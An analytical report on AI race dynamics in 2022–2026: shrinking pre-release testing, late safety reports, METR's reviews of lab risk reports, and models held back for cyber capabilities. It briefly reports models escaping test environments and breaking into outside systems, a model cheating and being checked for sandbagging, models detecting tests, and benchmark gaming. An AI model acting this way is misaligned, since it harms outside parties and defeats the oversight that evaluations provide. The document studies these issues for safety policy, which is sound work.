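Google's code red in 2022 and OpenAI's in 2025 are the best-documented responses. Both companies had a very large number of users, feared losing them to a competitor, and moved staff from other work to defend their main product. Only OpenAI could claim to be safety-focused, and its claim had weakened by 2025, so the similarity is modest evidence that a lab's market position affects its response more than its founding purpose does.

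Anthropic's best-documented response was to release the first Claude only after ChatGPT had made a release seem less harmful, whereas Google and OpenAI reacted to a threat. None of the reports on the later clusters shows Anthropic moving a date to beat a competitor. However, journalists have obtained far more internal material from Google and OpenAI, so Anthropic may look different only because outsiders know less about it.

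Anthropic may have released models faster in 2026 because AI was doing more of the research, rather than in response to rivals. An article on 凤凰网 gave this explanation for the fall in the company's average interval between models, from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI development work that Claude could lead by itself had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

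In theory, a concern for safety should make some difference, because it can lower enmity between labs. OpenAI's charter came close to zero enmity (e = 0) when it promised to help a careful rival that was near AGI. Altman's remark about oxygen suggests more enmity. But even a lab without enmity has a reason to hurry if it thinks its rivals are careless.

A small change to the 2013 model can show this. There are again two teams with μ = 1, but one cares only about avoiding disaster, whoever wins. If that team expects its rival to choose s = 0.6, its own best choice is about 0.93. It accepts a little more risk to win more often, because its AI would still be safer than the rival's. If it expects the rival to take no precautions, its best choice falls to 0.33.

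Such a team can also be wrong about its rival. Two teams without enmity could both choose full safety and lose nothing by it. But if each expects the other to choose a safety level of 0.3, both will choose about 0.63, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 37%.

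## Whether faster releases cut into safety testing

In game-theory models of AI races, competing teams give up some safety to improve their chances of winning. The simplest way for a lab to do that is to spend less time testing a model before releasing it. Staff and outside testers have said that OpenAI cut its testing time sharply between 2023 and 2025, but it is harder to establish whether the tests got worse.

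### How long testers had

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's preparedness team, which looks for catastrophic risks, had tested GPT-4o in one week before its launch that May. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three unnamed people said some safety staff had felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet its leaders' launch date, and one of them said the company had "basically failed at the process".

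A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the schedule was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had booked human testers in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future.

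With the fallback, OpenAI could have kept its launch date without releasing a model that had failed testing, which makes the week look less reckless than the party does. But the fallback protected the public only from dangers the team could find in a week. The Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, also had limited time to study them.

Testers were still complaining a year later. In April 2025 the Financial Times spoke to eight OpenAI staff and outside testers who had "just days" for work that would normally take several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the testing had also become less thorough and had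 fewer resources.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. When another publication asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's new Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the framework no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI may therefore have saved some of the time by testing for fewer dangers.

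Many outlets repeated the Financial Times's figures, but all of those reports rely on the same eight people. The figures also combine the time given to OpenAI's staff with the time given to outside testers. A lab could test a model for weeks in-house and still give outside testers only a few days.

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, the first launch under the new framework. OpenAI concluded that neither reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. METR said it had tested both models before release "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software for turning them into agents. It expected that more effort would have improved their performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR's scores were therefore more like a minimum than a measurement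 of the models' full abilities. METR did not say in that statement how many days it had.

METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic's API before the model's release on 1 September 2026, and could read the model's reasoning. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

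| Model | Tester | Reported time | Developer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Staff and outside testers | Six months | – |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Enough time, but "squeezed" |
| New OpenAI models (spring 2025) | Staff and outside testers | Days, sometimes less than a week | Automated tests had saved time |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | "Relatively short" | – |
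| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | – |

These figures support a fall in testing time at OpenAI from months to days, but they do not show a further fall since 2025. The rows come from different kinds of tester, so they do not form a single trend.

The public has also begun to get results from outside evaluations sooner. METR published its evaluation of GPT-4o 86 days after the launch and its evaluation of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 132 days, judging by the dates in METR's *Evaluation reports*. In 2025 it published reports on GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI released each model. An evaluator can publish this quickly by testing an unfinished version, as METR did with o1, but those tests could not have caught a problem that OpenAI introduced later.

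### Missing and late safety reports

Publication dates are easier to check than testing time, because anyone can see when a system card appears.

| Release | Developer | Days until the safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI | 87 |
| Deep Research, February 2025 | OpenAI | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google | 22 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | OpenAI | None published |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | OpenAI | 0 |
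| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI | 42 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic | 0 |

The delays did not grow as releases became more frequent. The longest was in 2024, when OpenAI released a flagship model about every 103 days by Segreto's count. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.1 in the same week but published a full system card only for o3, because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

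Since January 2026, California law has required developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, but most of the Claude models released that year may fall below the law's computing threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less willing company that trained its models as efficiently might not have to publish a report.

By 2026 a common complaint was that labs had not followed their own rules. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity, without safeguards that its framework required. These safeguards protect against a model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities during large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in this case. Experts raised the question again in July, after OpenAI's models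 had attacked outside systems. Publishing a system card promptly does not settle this kind of dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the rules mean.

Even a safety report published on time can go out of date before outsiders finish analyzing it. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon had largely invalidated his analysis of the model and safety cards for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released two weeks earlier.

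### Whether outside review keeps up

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on the models it had by 15 July, including some it had not released. It raised its rating of the danger that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR published its review of that part of the report on 20 October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they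 also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public version of the report suggested.

This reassurance lasts only as long as the models remain limited. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that models are rapidly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. If both claims are true, METR's main reason for thinking the risk low is becoming weaker and harder to check.

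The reviewers also called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company promised outside evaluators in September. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but did neither.

Anthropic had released several newer models by the time the review came out, though it may already have had some of them internally in July. METR's earlier reviews allow a rough comparison.

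| METR's review | Newest models covered | Days until the review | Newer Opus models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, 28 October 2025 | Opus 4.1 (5 August 2025) | 84 | None |
| Sabotage, 12 March 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 35 | None |
| Automated research, 8 May 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 92 | Opus 4.7 |
| Misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Models up to 15 July 2026 | 97 | Opus 5 and 5.5 |
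| Automated research, 5 November 2026 | Models up to 15 July 2026 | 113 | Opus 5 and 5.5 |

The reviews differ in scope, so the longer waits could reflect harder questions. Anthropic also took time to write the reports that METR reviewed. But a wait of about three months matters more when Opus models come out 60 days apart than it did when they came out 111 days apart.

In March, METR (2026) warned that Opus 4.6 could sometimes detect that it was being tested, which might weaken the evidence of its good behaviour. In May, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of automated research. By then, customers had been using Opus 4.7 for three weeks. If the problem had been a serious danger instead of a weak argument, METR would still have found it only after the next model was out.

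Safety tests can uncover a problem without anyone noticing. During a cybersecurity test in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system because someone had mistakenly connected the test to the internet. Anthropic released the finished model in February and did not discover the incident until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an earlier search of about 141,000 test records had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Automated testing had produced far more evidence than people could read, and Anthropic found the incident only while collecting records to share with METR, which counts in favour of outside review even when it is slow.

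### Faster tests, smaller updates and longer reports

Labs have three main answers to the worry about shorter testing. One is that automated tests do more in less time. Suppose testers working by hand have a 10% chance each day of finding a particular fault. Their chance of finding it within ten days is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If automation raises the daily chance to 30%, the chance of finding it within five days is about 83%, a level that manual testers would need 17 days to reach.

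METR's evaluation of GPT-5 somewhat supports this answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught it cheating many times. People would have taken much longer to read the same material.

But when a model recognises a test and behaves well because of it, the daily chance of finding a fault may be close to zero, and more days or faster tests would then help little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

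Labs also argue that small updates need less testing, as in Google's early-warning system. But a lab then has to know beforehand which changes are minor, and OpenAI got this wrong with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

Third, labs now report much more. Willison noted in May 2025 that the system card for Claude 4 had about 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic has also disclosed embarrassing facts. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, has sections on a training run that used examples of misaligned behaviour and on agents that had access to sensitive resources but ran without monitoring or restrictions.

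Longer reports are useful, but they do not always make claims easier to test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. She adds that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to know whether training simply taught it to game the benchmark.

### A better measure than days

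Evaluators may have access to a model for much longer than they spend working on it. When METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025, the models were already public, so no company set a deadline. METR still spent only about one working day on bringing out each model's abilities, less than it had spent on some earlier models. The limit in this case was METR's own time, so more access would not have helped without more staff.

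Counting testing days per model also doesn't account for the number of models released. The six months of testing for GPT-4 was 18% of the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If METR had two weeks with every flagship from Anthropic, which released one every 29 days on average in early 2026, it would be testing for almost half the year. Each model would get far less attention than GPT-4 did, but testers would have repeated chances to find a fault that several versions shared.

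Testers' access to information can matter more than how much time they have. METR became more confident in its GPT-5 results when OpenAI answered a checklist about whether anything might make them misleading. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes its access to unredacted drafts and other internal material, which provided evidence it could not have gotten from more time with a public API.

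A better measure is the detection rate, the proportion of serious faults that testing would catch. Suppose 10% of new models have a serious fault. If tests catch half of them, about 5.3% of the models that pass still have one. If tests catch 90%, the figure is about 1.1%. Time, automation and access all matter because they raise the detection rate. METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk also concerns this rate.

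A lab can estimate how often its testing catches faults by training faults into some models and giving those models to testers who do not know what to look for. Anthropic already uses evidence of this kind in its *Risk Report* (2026), where one claim draws on the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes". The estimate could be too high, since planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves, but it would still let the lab compare this year's testing with last year's.

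METR has suggested separating risk assessment from the release schedule. In June 2026, it called periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment than assessing a single model at its public release (METR, 2026). Periodic assessments would also cover models that staff use before release. Speed would still be a problem, because a fast enough lab could build a much more capable model between two assessments.

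### Safety-focused labs and the others

Anthropic has the best record on most of these measures. It has let outsiders review its arguments about risk and has published reports on unreleased models. OpenAI has worked with outside testers for longer than most labs, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government testing institutes, jointly evaluated a version of o1 before its release. But OpenAI also made the best-documented cuts in testing time, published GPT-4o's system card 87 days after the model's release, and released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI is therefore an example of a safety-focused lab that shortened its testing, unless it is excluded from that category, which would leave little more than Anthropic.

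All ten evaluations that METR listed as partnerships up to November 2025 concerned models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of risks from agents inside the participating companies. Google and Meta joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the pilot, but xAI and the Chinese labs did not take part. The gap in participation between safety-focused labs and other large American companies has therefore narrowed, except for xAI.

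The comparison is biased against labs that outsiders know more about. METR can criticise Anthropic's monitoring because Anthropic showed METR some of the evidence, and journalists learned that OpenAI had squeezed testing into a week because its staff talked to them. A lab that gives outsiders no information cannot attract the same detailed criticism, even if it tests less.

Some critics do not think outside review is much of a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and connections that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Even so, it published harsh judgments in May and October. Its lack of authority is the more serious problem, because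 no one had to act on its findings.

### What disclosure would settle the question

Outsiders could largely settle whether faster releases have cut into testing if labs published the same few facts about every release:

- when the lab finished the version it released, when staff began using it, and when the public could;
- when each group of testers got access, to which version, and how many hours they worked;
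- which planned tests the lab shortened or skipped, and whether any result delayed or changed the release;
- what share of deliberately planted faults the testers found.

If hours per model fell along with the release interval, a steady or rising detection rate would support the labs' claim that their tests had become more efficient, while a falling rate would support the critics. The records of delays would show whether a bad result can still stop a launch.

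Labs would have to keep the planted faults similar from year to year, or make them harder to find as models improve, and someone outside the company would need to check the results. The dates and hours would be much easier to publish. In November, Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's study of Anthropic's research because it might speed up other developers, but knowing how many days a lab spent testing a model would hardly help a rival build a better one.

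## What happened when a lab held a model back

Labs have sometimes delayed a model, or limited who could use it, because of test results or safety concerns. These cases show whether rivals then slow down, as would be expected if safety-focused labs set the pace. Anthropic kept the first Claude in-house in 2022, but OpenAI still launched ChatGPT that November. GPT-4, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are later, better-documented cases.

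A lab that holds back its best model can delay the public frontier only until a rival releases something as good. If the lab waits d days and its nearest rival is g days behind, the delay is the smaller of d and g, provided the rival keeps to its schedule. A lab with a year's lead can therefore delay the frontier by six months, but a lab with a two-week lead can delay it by two weeks at most.

### GPT-4 and "acceleration risk"

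OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. In the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the company wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. One reason was "acceleration risk", its term for the danger that competition would lower safety standards, spread bad habits and bring advanced AI sooner.

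OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the launch, such as its timing, publicity and sales method, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It also wrote that it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity has limited effect when a model offers new abilities that are easy to use. It did not name those launches, but ChatGPT fits the description well.

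OpenAI called its methods experimental and left the forecasters' probabilities out of the system card, so the card does not show how large an effect they expected. A separate analysis in the card concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mostly by raising demand for competing products there.

OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months, but the delay did little to calm competition among AI labs, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which used a weaker model, midway through that period. ChatGPT started the rush that forecasters were supposed to help the company avoid. Microsoft also put GPT-4 into Bing five weeks before the official release.

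The extra six months might have achieved more. OpenAI would then have released GPT-4 in mid-September 2023, after Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. None of these overtook GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI could probably have waited and still been first, which would have delayed the public frontier by the full six months. Microsoft would also have had to keep GPT-4 out of Bing, and Google was already hurrying because of ChatGPT. Even so, GPT-4 is the only case in which the lab had a long enough lead for a delay to matter.

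### Claude Mythos Preview

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that early signs in training had worried it enough to arrange, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before many of its staff could use the model. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. The model turned out to be able to find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, including in major operating systems and web browsers.

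On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a programme that gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic expected other models to have similar abilities before long and wanted defenders to start first.

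Anthropic's safety framework, which the company had loosened in February, did not require it to hold the model back. Anthropic stated in the system card that the decision did not come from the framework, and it thought the risk of catastrophe remained low by the framework's standards. Accepting a limit it could have avoided suggests that Anthropic was sincere. It also means that the written rules did not cover the danger that worried the company most.

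OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and opened it to programmers the next day. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well the new model found security flaws and judged it comparable to Mythos. Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that, unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was generally available. Schneier (2026) linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well with more help from its user, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*.

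OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at about its usual pace. It could not have built such a model in response to Mythos in sixteen days, and there is no sign that it took longer because Mythos was not public. For this kind of work, then, Anthropic's caution delayed the public frontier by about two weeks.

Anthropic did not slow its other releases either. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, and Opus 4.8 followed 42 days later, the shortest interval between any two Opus models. Part of Anthropic's plan was to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before using them on a Mythos-class one.

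The public got a Mythos-class model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. The release came 63 days after the announcement and 105 days after staff first used Mythos Preview. Amodei's figure of four months for the sacrifice is therefore slightly too high, unless he counted from before staff had the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough.

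Project Glasswing's partners had already used the model for several weeks by 7 April, so they had perhaps two months to find flaws before the public could use anything similar. They could have benefited from that time even if no other lab changed its plans, and slowing rivals was never the project's stated purpose.

The announcement may have added to the pressure on rivals. OpenAI's forecasters had predicted that both a longer wait and quieter publicity for GPT-4 would reduce acceleration. Anthropic delayed Mythos but advertised what it could do, publishing benchmark scores that it called the highest of any model on various coding tasks. A competitor that reads such an announcement learns what is possible and that customers cannot yet buy it. But the publicity also helped defenders prepare, more than a secret delay could have.

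### The Astra halt

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It described the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and said that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

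Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release, had not taken part in the incident. On 7 August, however, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Altman said the company needed "a little longer", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

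Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading lab had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos four months earlier, and OpenAI had done the same with GPT-2 in 2019, but both models were already built. This time OpenAI was also stopping training.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical standard. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the earlier safety update and repeats the Critical rating. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the model's release for extra safety testing.

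OpenAI limited the release for only a few days. A few organisations got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and programmers were to follow. By 8 September, Astra was generally available on Amazon's cloud service, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to approved testers.

It is unclear how long Astra was delayed. OpenAI did not give an original launch date in its August announcements, so the real delay may be longer or shorter than the 27 days between the two announcements. The largest run did not hold up this launch. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run was for future versions of the model, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, six days before the release. If the pause delayed anything, it was probably a later version such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

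OpenAI used the time to strengthen its safeguards. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that improvement may have come from work done before August.

Anthropic did not join the halt. It said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were slowing some releases or opening them to partners first, the article added, "but neither is stopping". Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before then, so its access must have begun by 18 August, the day OpenAI announced the training halt. Anthropic was therefore already preparing a launch when its closest rival slowed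 down.

In mid-August the technology writer Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the whole frontier seemed "sort of paused" and compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake. The comparison stopped fitting in early September, when new models came from Anthropic on the 1st, Meta and Google on the 2nd, and OpenAI on the 3rd.

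The delay may have done OpenAI little harm. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Astra a score of 61 on its general index, five points below Fable 5.1 and also below Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3. Opus 5 and Fable 5, which also scored slightly higher than Astra, were already on sale on 7 August, so Astra would not have ranked first on the index even if OpenAI had released it that day. Astra did better on other tests. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra, 90.2% for Fable 5 and 87.8% for Fable 5.1. The delay therefore probably made mathematicians wait longer for the best available model.

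### What rivals did during the delays

| Model | Length of delay | Stated reason | Rivals' releases meanwhile | Effect on the lab's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About seven months from the end of training | Safety work, partly from concern about a race | Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA, both for limited groups | Led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 63 days from the announcement to a public Mythos-class model | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | OpenAI led among public models; Fable 5 drew about level in June |
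| GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from the first announcement | Critical cybersecurity capability | Fable 5.1, Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | Behind two rivals on a general index, but ahead in some fields |

None of the three delays produced a visible slowdown at another lab. This is evidence against the strong form of the view that safety-focused labs set the pace, which holds that rivals speed up and slow down with the leader. The evidence is limited, though, because rivals plan their models months ahead, and a delay of 27 or 63 days ends before most of them could change their plans. Rivals also had good reason to expect each delay to be short, and a company that hears a competitor needs "a little longer" has little reason to slow down.

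Labs might also respond more to a competitor's success, as Google did after ChatGPT, than to its caution. When a competitor holds a model back, other labs don't lose users to it, but they also gain no reason to wait. Safety-focused labs may therefore have sped up the race by launching products and been unable to slow it down again by withholding them.

Rivals adopted a similar method of release. Ruberry noted that OpenAI's phased launch of Astra echoed Anthropic's handling of Mythos, and Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to cybersecurity defenders first. This fits Anthropic's claim that a leader can influence others to adopt safer practices, though all three companies faced the same danger and might have chosen this approach independently. They added a period of limited access but did not release models less often.

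### Delays that governments imposed

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest frontier models. Goldstein wrote in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the department cited national security without defining its concerns, and that Anthropic was openly disputing the order.

Anthropic had chosen to release the models before the government ordered it to limit who could use them, so this was not an example of a lab's restraint, as Mythos Preview and Astra were. The order also applied to only one company, which left competitors free to serve the customers it lost. Rivals kept releasing models that summer, but that is little evidence of how they would respond to a leader that slowed down by choice, or to a rule that applied to everyone.

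The Astra delay was OpenAI's own decision. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the company had informed the government voluntarily. However, the distinction between voluntary and forced delays is getting less clear. By August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release, so a lab could have delayed a model partly to show that it did not need to be forced. Anthropic had also been discussing Mythos Preview's abilities with US officials before it announced the limits.

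### Shortage of chips, and publicity

Siegler listed several less flattering explanations for the labs' caution that summer. They might have run short of computing power, wanted to cut their spending before selling shares, or hoped that alarm about dangerous models would lead to rules that kept competitors out.

A shortage of computing power is a plausible reason for Anthropic to have held back Mythos Preview. Once participants had used up their free credits, Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what OpenAI later charged for Astra. The high price could mean that the model was expensive to run and that Anthropic might not have had enough chips to serve everyone. But Anthropic also offered partners up to $100 million in free use, equal to 800 billion output tokens at that price, and meanwhile released two Opus models that needed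 chips of their own. This suggests that a shortage was not the whole reason, though only Anthropic's records of available capacity could rule out a shortage entirely.

The explanation fits Astra less well. OpenAI's new monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used, and a company whose only problem was a chip shortage would not have chosen a fix that needed more. OpenAI also made Astra widely available within days of its first release. Pausing the largest training run could have saved money for a time, but OpenAI restarted the run before the end of August.

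Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive, because saying that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recalled that Anthropic had originally judged the model it was now selling too dangerous to release. Both labs also stood to profit from the fear of hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and Glasswing introduced dozens of large organisations to an expensive new product.

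Still, the danger seems to have been real. The British institute's tests came from outside both companies, and Anthropic reported that maintainers had fixed the flaws it described. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, supported the limits in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. A lab can benefit from publicity and also have a good reason for caution, so the more useful evidence is a sacrifice that publicity would not make up for. OpenAI's halt in training is therefore more convincing than either limited release. It set back research on models that customers had not heard of, and OpenAI could have advertised Astra's hacking skills without halting training.

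### Releases after the pacing essays

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his first essay calling for a slowdown. The three leading American labs then released the following models by early December.

| Lab | Releases from 12 September to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 (22 September), Sonnet 5.5 (28 September), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October), GPT-6.2 Astra and a new Sol (17 November) |
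| Google | Four Gemini 4 models, including Argon (13 October) and Carbon (28 October for selected users, 10 November for the public) |

Anthropic released a new flagship ten days after its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. Opus 5.5 came after the usual interval of about two months. Fable 5.1 had come 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed about ten weeks later. On 6 October Anthropic also opened its security programme to more professionals, with three levels of access to its most capable models.

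These dates show that Amodei's appeal had no immediate effect on releases, including Anthropic's own, and that OpenAI and Google did not treat it as a reason to wait. He may still have been sincere, since he was asking mainly for rules that would bind every company, and Anthropic must have nearly finished Opus 5.5 when he wrote.

On 30 November, Anthropic promised to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. This is a better test because it affects a model the company has not yet built. If that model would have led for the typical seven weeks, the delay could hold back the public frontier by six weeks. If a competitor is only 16 days behind, as OpenAI was in April on cybersecurity, the delay will hold back the public frontier by 16 days, and Anthropic will lose first place for the rest of the delay.
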